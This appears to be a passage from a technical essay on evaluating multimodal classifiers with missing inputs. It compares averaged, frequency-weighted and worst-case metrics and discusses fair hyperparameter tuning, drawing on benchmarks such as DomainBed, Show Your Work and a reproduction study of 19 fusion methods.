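| ShaSpec | 45.98 | 45.43 | 63.45 | 51.62 | 45.71 | 45.43 |
| MMANet | 49.11 | 42.06 | 64.66 | 51.94 | 45.59 | 42.06 |

MMANet leads by 0.3 points if the average includes the complete condition, and ShaSpec leads by 0.1 if it doesn't. Those gaps are too small to mean much in single runs. The 3.4-point gap between their lowest scores is more substantial, but neither average shows it.

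Printed averages are also worth recomputing. On the emotion dataset CREMA-D, Wei and colleagues report averages of 57.94 for ShaSpec and 57.66 for MMANet, but the three scores in the MMANet column average 58.02, which puts MMANet ahead. Their own method leads both by more than three points with either average.

*State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2026) includes the complete condition among seven combinations of text, sound and video to check that training for robustness hasn't made the model worse when nothing is missing. Averaging this condition with the others defeats the purpose, since a gain with missing inputs can hide a loss with complete ones. Sui and colleagues report the two changes separately. For the models that combine features from standard text and image networks, their edit raised F1 by 3.49 points without the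 image and lowered it by 0.09 with both inputs. The average of the two changes, 1.70, wouldn't show that the edit barely lowered F1 with both inputs.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

An equal average gives the same weight to the condition where every sensor works and the condition where only one does, although the first is far more common on a device with reliable sensors. Clinger's scores for LINet on SUN RGB-D show how much the weighting matters. The weighted row assumes that the depth sensor fails for 5% of images and the colour camera for 1%, independently.

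| Summary | Without modality dropout | With modality dropout | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 43.5 | 45.2 | 1.7 |
| RGB only | 15.0 | 33.7 | 18.7 |
| Depth only | 14.4 | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Mean of all three | 24.3 | 38.2 | 13.9 |
| Mean of RGB only and depth only | 14.7 | 34.7 | 20.0 |
| Weighted by frequency | 41.8 | 44.5 | 2.7 |
| Lowest | 14.4 | 33.7 | 19.3 |

Dropout raises accuracy by 20 points on days when a sensor fails and by 2.7 points on average over all days, so the reported gain depends on the summary used.

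*Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* applies frequency weights to its four inputs: RGB, depth, an event camera and lidar. If each of $n$ sensors fails independently with probability $p$, and $A_S$ is the score when only the sensors in the set $S$ work, the expected score is

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1-p^n}\sum_{S \neq \varnothing} p^{\,n-|S|}\,(1-p)^{|S|}\,A_S$$

The factor in front removes the case in which every sensor has failed. At $p = 0.5$, every combination gets the same weight, so the formula becomes the plain mean. A paper that reports the plain mean therefore implicitly assumes that each sensor is broken half the time.

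The table gives the mean intersection over union of five segmentation models. The plain mean covers all 15 input combinations, including the complete one.

| Model | All four inputs | Plain mean | $p$ = 20% | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 5% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNeXt | 66.33 | 37.90 | 54.46 | 60.41 | 63.38 | 2.86 |
| GeminiFusion | 66.92 | 37.07 | 54.33 | 60.62 | 63.77 | 1.70 |
| MAGIC | 66.10 | 44.97 | 58.66 | 62.68 | 64.47 | 1.62 |
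| MAGIC++ | 67.34 | 44.85 | 59.18 | 63.52 | 65.50 | 1.64 |
| StitchFusion | 68.20 | 41.98 | 58.02 | 63.29 | 65.80 | 1.59 |

MAGIC has the highest plain mean, although it has the lowest score of the five with complete inputs. The paper's text names MAGIC++ as the leader on the plain mean, but its table has MAGIC ahead by 0.12. When the conditions are weighted for failure rates, MAGIC++ leads at 20% and 10%, and StitchFusion leads at 5%. At 5%, the complete condition has 81% of the weight, compared with 7% in the plain mean, so the ranking moves towards the one for complete inputs.

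The formula assumes that sensors fail independently and equally often. Heavy rain can degrade a lidar and a camera at once, which would make two missing inputs more common than the formula predicts. As with F1, the weighted sum only approximates the intersection over union on a real mixture of working and failed sensors. Since few authors know their readers' failure rates, it is most useful to publish the score in every condition, so that readers can compute their own weighted averages.

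### What a low minimum means

In the segmentation table, the five models' lowest scores range from 1.59 to 2.86, all with lidar alone, which ties with the event camera in one case. CMNeXt ranks as the most robust by this measure, although it relies heavily on RGB and its score drops more than the others' without it. None of the models is usable with lidar alone, so a difference of 1.3 points there shouldn't decide the ranking.

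A minimum accuracy near zero could mean that the remaining input carries too little information or that the model learned to depend on the missing input. Distinguishing the two would take a model trained on lidar alone, which the benchmark doesn't include. For rooms, the unimodal references show that most of the accuracy LINet with dropout loses in its worst condition is due to the missing information.

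Comparing each score with its own reference also gives a different worst case, the largest shortfall against the reference, or largest dependence loss. For LINet with dropout, this is 2.3 points, when RGB is the only input. It occurs in the condition where the user would gain most by switching to another model, and low accuracy caused only by an uninformative input doesn't determine it.

McKinzie and colleagues describe a similar standard, graceful degradation, in which a model performs not much worse on the remaining inputs than one trained on those same inputs. They also report a different quantity, the share of its full-input score that a model retains. Without the title text, their contrastive model trained on all three AudioSet inputs kept 84.8% of its score, compared with 74.3% for one pretrained by reconstructing masked inputs.

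If the 84.8% retained refers to their fine-tuned model, which scored 49.4 with all inputs, the score without text was about 41.9. A model trained and tested on audio and video alone scored 43.7. Of the 7.5 points lost, about 5.7 come from losing the information in the titles and 1.8 from the model's learned dependence on them. The retained share reflects both losses.

The fraction of accuracy retained when an input is missing also favors models that are less accurate with complete inputs. A classifier that ignores depth retains 100% of its accuracy when depth fails. LINet with dropout retains 75%, but it is 9 points more accurate than the RGB reference when both sensors work and only 2.3 points less accurate when depth fails.

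The spread between conditions can also make a poor model look good. Lin and colleagues summarise each method by its average over the missing-input scenarios, which they call competence, and by the standard deviation across those scenarios, which they call resilience, with a smaller deviation counting as better. LINet without dropout scores 15.0 and 14.4 in its two missing-input conditions, a difference of 0.6 points, while LINet with dropout scores 33.7 and 35.7, a difference of 2.0. Judged by spread alone, the model without dropout is more resilient, even though its scores collapse when an input is missing. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting both numbers together, and readers should consider the spread only alongside the average.

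### Taking the minimum before or after averaging over runs

With several training runs there is more than one way to compute the worst-input accuracy. Suppose a method has these accuracies in three runs with different seeds (the numbers are invented):

| Run | RGB only | Depth only | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 50 | 57 | 50 |
| 3 | 58 | 51 | 51 |
| Mean | 56.0 | 53.3 | 51.0 |

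A paper could call any of three numbers the worst-case accuracy. Averaging each condition over runs and then taking the lower average gives 53.3. Taking the lower score in each run and then averaging gives 51.0. The lowest single score is 50.

The mean of the per-run minimums can never exceed the minimum of the means. In every run, the lower score is at most the RGB-only score, so the average of the lower scores is at most the RGB-only average. The same holds for depth. The average of the lower scores is therefore at most the smaller of the two averages:

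$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} \min_c a_{c,s} \;\le\; \min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} a_{c,s}$$

where $a_{c,s}$ is the accuracy in condition $c$ and run $s$, and $N$ is the number of runs. The two sides are equal only if one condition is the lowest (or tied for it) in every run. In the example the weak condition changes, from depth in runs 1 and 3 to RGB in run 2.

The choice of calculation can change which method ranks higher. For example, a second method that scores 53 with RGB only and 52 with depth only in all three runs would have a worst-input accuracy of 52 by either calculation. It would score 1.3 points below the first method on the minimum of the means, but 1.0 point above it on the mean of the minimums.

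The minimum of the means estimates a training method's average accuracy in its weakest condition, while the mean of the per-run minimums estimates the accuracy of one trained model in that model's weakest condition. The second is what a robot maker who trains once and ships the result will get. Because the choice of calculation can easily change the result, a paper should state which one it used and name the condition that produced the minimum. Publishing the score for every run and condition takes one extra table and lets readers compute both.

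Random variation between runs tends to make measured worst-case accuracy lower than its true value. If two conditions have the same true accuracy and independent, normally distributed variation between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lower of the two scores will on average be 1.1 points below the true value. With seven such conditions, the gap is 2.7 points. Averaging three runs per condition before taking the minimum reduces these gaps to about 0.7 and 1.6 points. The effect is smaller in practice because scores from the same trained model tend to rise and fall together. Still, a method tested in seven conditions will tend to have a lower minimum than the same method tested in two, so minimums are comparable only over the same set of conditions.

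The order of averaging doesn't affect the average as long as every run covers every condition, but it does affect the error bar. Sui and colleagues average over model variants within each seed, then compute the standard deviation over the three seed-level averages. In the invented example, the per-run averages are 56.0, 53.5 and 54.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3, although the standard deviation is 5.3 for RGB only and 3.2 for depth only. The average can be stable even when accuracy in each condition varies widely, if the variations happen to offset each other.

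### Seven conditions in face anti-spoofing

A face anti-spoofing model classifies camera input as a real face or an attack, such as a printed photograph of a face. CASIA-SURF, a dataset for this task, has RGB, depth and infrared images, which give seven input conditions. Because all its inputs are images of the same scene, it is closer to room classification than a dataset with text or sound would be, but it has only two classes.

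The standard metric for face anti-spoofing is the average classification error rate, the mean of the share of attacks the model accepts and the share of real faces it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The worst input condition is the one with the highest error rate. Code that finds worst-case accuracy by taking the minimum would, if applied to this metric, return the model's best condition, usually the one with all three inputs.

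*Probabilistic Conformal Distillation for Enhancing Missing Modality Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for all seven input conditions. The table has one row per condition and includes the paper's method, PCD, four other methods from its comparison, and DMRNet, for which Wei and colleagues used the same split and type of encoder. The averages are recomputed from the seven scores and differ from the published ones by at most 0.15.

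| Inputs available | Trained on complete data only | Separate model per condition | MMANET | ETMC | DMRNet | PCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 23.03 | 10.01 | 8.57 | 7.91 | 8.23 | 7.23 |
| Depth | 17.10 | 4.45 | 2.27 | 4.73 | 2.01 | 2.20 |
| Infrared | 49.53 | 11.65 | 10.04 | 7.54 | 8.98 | 5.66 |
| RGB and depth | 10.40 | 3.41 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| RGB and infrared | 41.02 | 6.32 | 3.01 | 4.56 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
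| Depth and infrared | 11.26 | 3.54 | 1.18 | 1.46 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All three | 1.40 | 1.23 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average | 21.96 | 5.80 | 3.94 | 4.05 | 3.56 | 2.94 |
| Highest | 49.53 | 11.65 | 10.04 | 7.91 | 8.98 | 7.23 |

The model trained only on complete data has a 1.4% error rate with all three inputs and is no better than guessing with infrared alone. Chen and colleagues describe its weakness using its RGB-only error, which is 21.6 points higher than its error with all three inputs, although its infrared-only error is more than 48 points higher.

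MMANET does better than ETMC on average (3.94 against 4.05, where lower is better) but worse in the worst condition (10.04 against 7.91). The same is true of DMRNet. Of the four robust methods, ETMC therefore ranks last on average but second in the worst condition, and a paper that reported only one of these measures would miss the difference. PCD ranks first on both. All these are single figures without error bars, so the 0.11-point difference in average between MMANET and ETMC may well be due to chance. The 2.1-point difference in the worst condition is less likely to be.

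The separate models provide a reference for each condition. MMANET does worst with infrared alone, but the separate infrared model has an even higher error, 11.65, so MMANET's high error there is probably due mostly to how little infrared reveals. MMANET beats the reference in all seven conditions. ETMC beats it in six but does worse with depth only, where its error is 4.73 and the reference's is 4.45. Neither the average nor the worst score would reveal this shortfall. MMANET also does better than ETMC on the largest shortfall against the reference.

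However, the specialised models used as the reference may be too weak. PCD, MMANET and DMRNet each use one set of weights for all conditions and beat a specialised model in every condition, including the complete one. A single network can learn something from the extra inputs that still helps when they are missing, but under-trained specialised models would produce the same pattern.

On CeFA, a harder dataset with the same three inputs, Chen and colleagues tested on ethnic groups and types of attack that were absent from training. PCD's average error is 22.6%, against 27.9% for MMANET and 28.0% for ETMC. All three do worst with infrared only, where PCD's error is 34.8% and MMANET's is 35.6%. PCD therefore improves on MMANET by more than five points on average but by less than one point in the worst condition. The separate infrared model had an error of 36.2%, which again suggests that the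 infrared input limits accuracy, at least for this kind of network.

The share of accuracy retained can also hide a large difference in error. On CASIA-SURF, PCD's error with RGB alone is almost ten times its error with all inputs (7.23% against 0.74%), yet it retains 93.5% of its accuracy. Comparisons of gains similarly depend on whether they are measured in points or in relative terms. When Wei and colleagues added a term to their training loss that gives extra attention to the hardest combinations, the infrared-only error fell from 10.60% to 8.98% and the error with all inputs fell from 1.43% to 0.66%. The infrared-only error fell by twice as many points (1.6 against 0.8) but by a smaller proportion (15% against 54%).

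### The worst random version of a corruption

Another option is to take the worst case over random versions of the same damage. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 273 multiple-choice questions to test 14 language models that accept text, sound, and pictures or video. They damaged one or more of the inputs in 14 ways, for example by dropping words, adding visual noise or muting part of the sound. For damage with a random element, they created up to three versions of each question's input and reported the mean accuracy over versions and the accuracy in the worst version.

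The two differ by about 2 points or less in the cells they examined, which were each model's weakest condition for each input. They conclude that using another summary wouldn't change their main findings. The calculation averages over all questions before taking the minimum over versions. A stricter rule would count a question as correct only if the model answered every version correctly, and by the inequality above, that score could not be higher.

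That 2-point gap does not reflect the worst input condition, where accuracy was much lower. Kang and colleagues also removed each input entirely. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.2% with all inputs to 78.5% without sound, 71.0% without vision and 63.2% without text. Across the 14 models, the most damaging removal lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 points; it was text for 11 models and vision for the other three. A paper that reported a small gap between "mean" and "worst" computed from random versions alone could make a model look far more robust than it is.

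A corrupted input can reduce accuracy more than a missing one. With heavy visual noise, four of the 14 models were less accurate than with no vision, by 0.4 to 6.0 points. One model did equally well either way, and nine did better with the noise. The largest drop was for Baichuan-Omni-1.5, which scored 55.8% without vision and 49.8% with noisy vision. With 273 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so some of the smaller differences are probably chance. Kang and colleagues also excluded noisy versions that human checkers couldn't interpret. If a room classifier's depth sensor is more likely to return corrupted data than nothing, the minimum accuracy over "both", "RGB only" and "depth only" may therefore miss the worst condition.

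## Tuning hyperparameters fairly

Every average or worst-case accuracy is measured on one trained version of a method, which researchers usually choose with a hyperparameter sweep. If they run a longer sweep for one method than for another, the ranking partly reflects the difference in tuning, and a method that trails by two points may only need a better learning rate.

### How a sweep produces a false winner

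Suppose two methods are equally good, and with randomly chosen hyperparameters each has a mean validation accuracy of 60 with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 trials will average 63.1 and the best of 100 will average 65.0. Researchers who run 100 trials for their own method and 10 for its rival will therefore see an average lead of about two points from the extra tuning alone.

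Part of the gain from a longer sweep is luck on the validation images and disappears on the test set. The rest is real, because some settings are better than others. The real gain distorts a comparison more, because it remains on the test set and looks like an advantage of the method, even though the rival would have gained as much from an equally long sweep.

A baseline left at its default settings is the extreme case, with a tuning budget of one trial. Those defaults were often chosen for another dataset or network. Researchers also know their own method best, so they tend to search a better range of hyperparameters for it. Even within one group, a baseline's results can change a lot, as those of Garcia and colleagues' colour-only network did between their two papers.

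Selecting on the test set inflates the reported score because it favors models that were lucky on those images. NYU Depth V2 has 654 test images, so an overall accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. If 20 equally good models made independent errors, the best would on average score more than 3 points above its true accuracy. Models trained on the same data make many of the same errors, which reduces the inflation, but a much smaller inflation could still produce a one-point lead. MULTIBENCH++ selects on test data by design, and Reza and colleagues probably chose a loss weight that way on Food-101. Keeping the training checkpoint with the highest test accuracy has the same effect, though people seldom think of it as tuning.

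### The expected best of k trials

A single best score does not show how many trials produced it. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score from $k$ trials, for every $k$ up to the number run.

The derivation assumes random search, in which each trial draws its hyperparameters independently from the same ranges. The best of $k$ trials is at most $v$ only if all $k$ trials score at most $v$, so

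$$P(\text{best of } k \le v) = P(V \le v)^k$$

where $V$ is the score of one random trial. Nobody knows $P(V \le v)$ exactly, but the share of completed trials that scored at most $v$ is an estimate of it. With $B$ completed trials, sorted from the lowest score $v_{(1)}$ to the highest $v_{(B)}$, the expected best is

$$\hat{E}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^k\right]$$

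Take four trials that scored 60, 62, 64 and 70. For $k = 1$, every weight is 1/4, and the expected best is the plain mean, 64. For $k = 2$, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16:

$$\hat{E}_2 = \frac{60 + 3 \times 62 + 5 \times 64 + 7 \times 70}{16} = 66$$

Doubling the budget from one trial to two is worth two points with no change to the method.

The estimate tends to be too low. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves this and derives an unbiased alternative, which averages the best score from every set of $k$ different trials. The six pairs in the example have best scores of 62, 64, 64, 70, 70 and 70, with a mean of 66.7. The formula above gives a lower value because it also includes pairs that repeat a trial, such as 60 and 60.

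| Budget $k$ | Formula above | Unbiased alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 70.0 |

Bias can reverse a comparison between models. In simulations that Tang and colleagues built from real tuning results, a simple network appeared to beat a more complex one at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the complex network's true expected best score was higher.

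The unbiased version can also mislead, because it varies more from one sweep to the next. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, then repeatedly drew smaller sweeps of 15 to 30 trials from them. When they compared the classifiers at the full budget of each smaller sweep, the unbiased estimate picked the wrong one more often than the 2019 formula did. At the full budget, the unbiased estimate is the highest score found, as the last row of the table shows, so comparing the classifiers' best scores, as most papers do, was less reliable than using the 2019 formula. They recommend the 2019 formula for this reason, and found that the two estimates nearly agree once a sweep has 100 trials.

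Resampling the trials, the usual way to get error bars, isn't reliable for either version. Tang and colleagues found that at a budget of 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The formula also assumes independent trials, so it fails for sweeps that use earlier results to pick the next settings, as Clinger's 500-trial sweeps do. And because it describes validation scores, its results still include luck on the validation images.

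### When the budget decides the winner

Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random hyperparameter trials each for logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a five-class sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected best accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the neural network did for larger budgets. After all 50 trials, the best accuracies were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Researchers could therefore truthfully report either model as the better one by choosing the budget.

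A tuning budget can be measured in training time as well as in number of trials. One training run took 39 seconds for the neural network on a GPU and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU, so 25 trials of logistic regression took as long as one of the neural network. Another experiment used training time as the budget and compared three ways of supplying a classifier with pretrained word features. The fastest method did best with budgets under 2 hours, the middle one between about 6 hours and a day, and the slowest at 10 days.

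They also estimated how much tuning had produced published scores. For SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the expected best score matched the published one after 2 trials for a word-overlap baseline and after 20 for the model proposed by the dataset's creators. The original paper doesn't describe its tuning, so these numbers are only estimates, but they suggest that the new model was tuned more than the baseline. With a large budget, every model clearly beat its published score, and which model scored best depended on the budget.

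Giving each method the same number of trials does not by itself make a comparison fair. Modality dropout adds two or three hyperparameters to a plain model, while Lluna, the pool of cooperating unimodal models, adds many more. A small equal budget tends to favour simple methods, because twenty trials cover a smaller space much better. The search ranges matter too, since years of experience have narrowed them for popular models. Plotting each method's expected best result against the budget shows whether the complex method was still improving when the trials ran out.

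A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion if the method with fewer trials wins. If a method with 20 trials beats one with 500, more trials could only have helped it. If the method with 500 trials wins, its lead may come from the method or from the budget. Readers often lack the information to apply this rule, though. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues (2019) sampled, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

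### Which validation score to select by

A multimodal classifier has one validation score per input condition, but a hyperparameter sweep needs a single number to maximise. Here are invented validation accuracies for a room classifier trained at each of three modality dropout rates.

| Dropout rate | Both inputs | RGB only | Depth only | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 20 | 18 | 29.7 | 18 |
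| 0.3 | 50 | 38 | 31 | 39.7 | 31 |
| 0.6 | 46 | 37 | 34 | 39.0 | 34 |

The best dropout rate depends on the selection criterion, and none of the criteria here is wrong in itself. Selecting by the score with both inputs gives a rate of 0, selecting by the mean gives 0.3, and selecting by the lowest score gives 0.6. The rate of 0.6 loses four points with both inputs and gains three with depth only. If depth fails for 5% of images and RGB for 1%, as in the earlier weighting, rates of 0 and 0.3 both score about 49, within 0.1 points of each other.

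Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) give a real example in their domain generalisation benchmark, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* Domain generalisation means performing well on data from a source absent from training, such as another language or a different kitchen. They trained a plain model with and without modality dropout to recognise actions from video and sound, and tested both on unfamiliar kinds of footage. These are test accuracies averaged over three target domains and three seeds.

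| Model | Both inputs | Video only | Sound only | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 68.93 | 67.10 | 28.54 | 54.86 |
| With dropout | 68.88 | 68.17 | 32.68 | 56.58 |

If validation scores followed the same pattern, choosing the model that scores best with both inputs would rule out dropout over a difference of 0.05 points, which is noise. With sound only, the chosen model would then score four points lower than the one trained with dropout.

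The same benchmark has a much larger reversal. In one task, nine methods were trained to tell positive from negative opinions in English videos and then tested on Chinese ones. GMP, which adjusts each modality's gradients, came third with all inputs present, at 64.47%. Without the sound it fell by 30.20 points to 34.27%, the worst of the nine. NEL, which was eighth with all inputs at 61.39%, lost only 8.53 points and came second without the sound. Choosing GMP over NEL because of its score on complete data would have been a mistake for a device with an unreliable microphone.

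Dong and colleagues chose the hyperparameters of every method on validation data from the training domains, with no input removed. No method was therefore tuned for missing sound, and another setting of GMP might have lost far less accuracy. The benchmark can't show whether a method is fragile or only the chosen setting is. The shift from English to Chinese also matters, since removing the text left accuracy unchanged or raised it for all nine methods. The results without sound have no error bars, but the change in accuracy differs by 22 points between NEL and GMP, which is hard to attribute to seeds.

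For a robustness comparison, the sensible default is to select hyperparameters by the comparison's main reported metric. If that is average accuracy over RGB only and depth only, the sweep should maximise that average. Selecting by accuracy in the worst condition suits a claim about worst-input accuracy, but the minimum is a noisier target, and one uninformative input can determine the result of the whole search. Selecting by accuracy on complete inputs suits someone who wants to know how robust an ordinary, well-tuned model is.

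The tester has to use the same selection rule for every method. If the tester tunes the plain model on complete inputs and the new method on the average over conditions, part of the new method's gain comes from the selection rule. The plain model might have reached the same average with more weight decay or a shorter training run.

Scoring each trial in all three conditions requires only extra passes over the validation images, so one sweep is enough for all three rules. The tester should still fix the main rule before looking at test scores, since choosing the rule that gives the best results afterwards is another form of selection on the test set.

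The size of the validation set also limits how well a sweep can rank trials. Clinger's validation set for SUN RGB-D has about 970 images, so a plain accuracy near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Many of the top trials in a 500-trial sweep will differ by less than that.

### DomainBed as a model protocol

Image classification had the same problem earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed because papers on domain generalisation had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters. It covers seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each domain serves in turn as the test set for models trained on the other domains in its dataset.

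They compared nine methods, one of which was a plain baseline that pools all the training domains and minimises the average error. For each method and each hidden domain, they did the following:

1. Split every domain into 80% for training or final evaluation and 20% for choosing hyperparameters.
2. Drew 20 random settings from ranges that they published, and trained a network with each.
3. Selected among the 20 by a rule fixed in advance.
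4. Repeated the entire study three times, with new hyperparameters, new starting weights and new data splits, and reported the mean and standard error over the three repeats.

This required training 45,900 networks. The last step is unusual because most papers that report error bars tune once and then rerun the best setting with a few seeds, which leaves out the variation due to the search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wanted to know whether one method had beaten another only because of a lucky random search.

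*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) argues that an unbiased estimate of a method's performance needs a separate hyperparameter sweep for every data split, so $n$ splits with $T$ trials each require $n \times T$ training runs. Reusing one sweep takes fewer runs but biases the estimate. Dong and colleagues ran one sweep per method and task, trying the default setting and 10 random ones, then trained the best setting with two more seeds. This took 13 runs instead of the 33 needed for three full sweeps, but any luck in that search affects the results for all three seeds.

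With this protocol, the plain baseline matched or beat the specialised methods. No method exceeded its average over the seven datasets by more than one point under any selection rule. The baseline also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Those gains can't all be attributed to careful tuning, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and, on one dataset, more training images. They note that rival methods might improve with the same changes.

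They compared three selection rules, and the choice of rule mattered more than most of the methods did. The first picks the settings that do best on held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the domains left out. The third uses images from the test domain. They call this rule an oracle, do not consider it a valid benchmark, and limited it to 20 evaluations per method. The table compares the plain baseline with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every domain.

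| Selection by | Plain, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Plain, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between image and label changes from domain to domain. On this dataset, IRM is level with the baseline when hyperparameters are chosen by the ordinary rule, and 11.7 points ahead when they are chosen by the oracle, which sees test data. IRM can evidently learn something that the baseline can't, but the ordinary rule doesn't find the right settings. That is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold that a method without a stated way of choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete.

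A room classifier poses a similar problem if the tester doesn't know how the depth sensor will fail. Tuning and testing on blank depth maps is fair if the sensor really produces blank maps when it fails. If it might instead freeze on an old frame, tuning on the frozen frames that will appear in the test amounts to using an oracle. Holding out one type of failure during tuning, as the left-out-domain rule holds out a domain, would be closer to the real situation.

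The protocol is feasible for RGB and depth. With 20 trials and three repeats per method, one dataset takes 360 training runs for six methods: two unimodal references, a plain multimodal model, the same model with dropout, and two newer methods. Clinger used 500 runs for a single sweep.

The finding about the plain baseline holds less consistently for multimodal models than Dong and colleagues suggest. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over a plain model. The best method led by about one point on sentiment, but by 8.3 on faults in electric motors and 5.1 on kitchen videos with sound. The limit of 10 trials may also explain part of the small gains, because complex methods have more settings to tune than a plain model and may have needed more trials. Dong and colleagues rule this out on the grounds that the limit handicaps every method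 equally.

### Nineteen methods and a simple baseline

In *Fusion or Confusion?*, Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) carried out the most extensive check of this kind on multimodal classifiers. They rebuilt 19 published methods and ran them on nine datasets with 2 to 23 modalities and 2,199 to 488,131 samples. Four datasets are medical, five concern emotion or sentiment in video, and none pairs colour with depth.

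They first surveyed how recent papers on multimodal methods had tested their proposals:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | 0% |
| Test of statistical significance | 0% |
| Cross-validation (repeating the test on different splits) | 11% |
| Error bars | 21% |
| Unimodal baselines | 82% |

The 0% for tuning depends on the study's standard. It probably means that no paper documented a systematic search for both the proposed method and its baselines, since it is unlikely that nobody adjusted a learning rate. The 82% is more encouraging, but Rheude and colleagues note that the unimodal baselines were not tuned the way the proposed methods were.

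The simple baseline, SimBaMM, gives each modality its own encoder, converts the outputs to tokens of the same size, and passes them to a standard transformer that makes the prediction. If a modality is missing, the transformer masks its tokens. The main comparison uses a version with one token per modality.

Every method used the same encoders on a given dataset, the same standard starting weights and, where possible, the same optimiser. Five-fold cross-validation kept each person's data on one side of each split. The sweeps used an adaptive search to minimise validation loss, whereas the tables report accuracy or AUROC. The simple baseline got 500 trials, which covered the sizes of the encoders and the transformer as well as the learning rate. Each other method started from the best settings from this search and got 100 more trials to tune its own hyperparameters and the optimiser.

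A statistical comparison across datasets covered 16 of the 19 methods. It estimates the probability of three results on a new dataset: the baseline ahead by more than one point, the method ahead by more than one point, or practical equivalence, meaning a difference of no more than one point. The table gives these probabilities for some of the methods.

| Compared with the simple baseline | Baseline ahead | Practically equivalent | Other ahead |
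|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled Mamba | 3% | 67% | 30% |
| MMPareto | 13% | 67% | 19% |
| ARL | 30% | 47% | 23% |
| MBT | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| AUG | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| DGL | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Best single modality | 53% | 6% | 41% |

No method had more than a 30% chance of a clear win. The simple baseline was not strong either, since the best single modality had a 41% chance of beating it by more than a point. On these datasets the extra modalities often added little, so sophisticated fusion had little room to show an advantage. The result might differ for images of rooms, where adding depth to RGB gains five to nine points.

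Coupled Mamba had the highest score on some datasets. On MIMIC Symile, which has 10,345 samples from intensive-care patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.660 (standard deviation over folds 0.027), compared with 0.632 (0.015) for the one-token baseline. Each pass through the training data took 254 seconds for Coupled Mamba and 12 seconds for the baseline.

### The missing-modality test on MIMIC Symile

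The remaining three methods (IMDer, MMP and ShaSpec) are the ones designed for missing inputs. Rheude and colleagues tested them on MIMIC Symile, where the task is to predict ten diagnoses, such as pneumonia or a fracture, from blood tests, a chest X-ray and an ECG. They fixed the mask for each sample before training, so a modality missing from a record stayed missing throughout. A missing rate of 15% means 15% of samples lack one modality and another 15% lack two.

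The three specialised methods performed about as well as the masked transformer at every rate, and none reliably beat it. The detailed scores apparently come from data with such gaps. IMDer has an AUROC of 0.627, the full baseline 0.626, the one-token baseline 0.593, and MMP and ShaSpec 0.582 each. The standard deviations range from 0.016 to 0.054.

This is weaker evidence against robust methods than it looks. On complete data, the X-ray alone scores 0.645, the blood tests 0.560 and the ECG 0.496, which is no better than guessing. Losing the ECG therefore barely lowers performance, while losing the X-ray removes most of the possible gain over guessing, whatever the method. With spreads as wide as 0.05, the test couldn't detect a modest advantage. It also addresses the hospital's question of how to learn from records with gaps, not what happens if a sensor fails later. It combines all the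 patterns of missing inputs into one score per missing rate, so it could hide a method's advantage under one pattern.

Rheude and colleagues offer one reason IMDer's published results may look better. Users following the instructions in its public code start from weights trained on the complete version of the same data, which a hospital with gaps in its records doesn't have, and then continue training with inputs missing.

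### Leakage and test-set selection on CREMA-D

Rheude and colleagues did a case study of AUG, a method that strengthens the weaker modality during training, using CREMA-D, a dataset of videos of actors. The AUG paper was an oral presentation at a major conference in 2025, and all its supporting experiments outside the results tables used CREMA-D.

They found two faults in the original test. The split had only a training set and a test set, so the original researchers had selected their model on the test set. The same actors also appeared in both sets, although the dataset's maintainers advise against it. A network can then score well by learning how a particular actor looks and sounds when angry, without learning to recognise anger in general.

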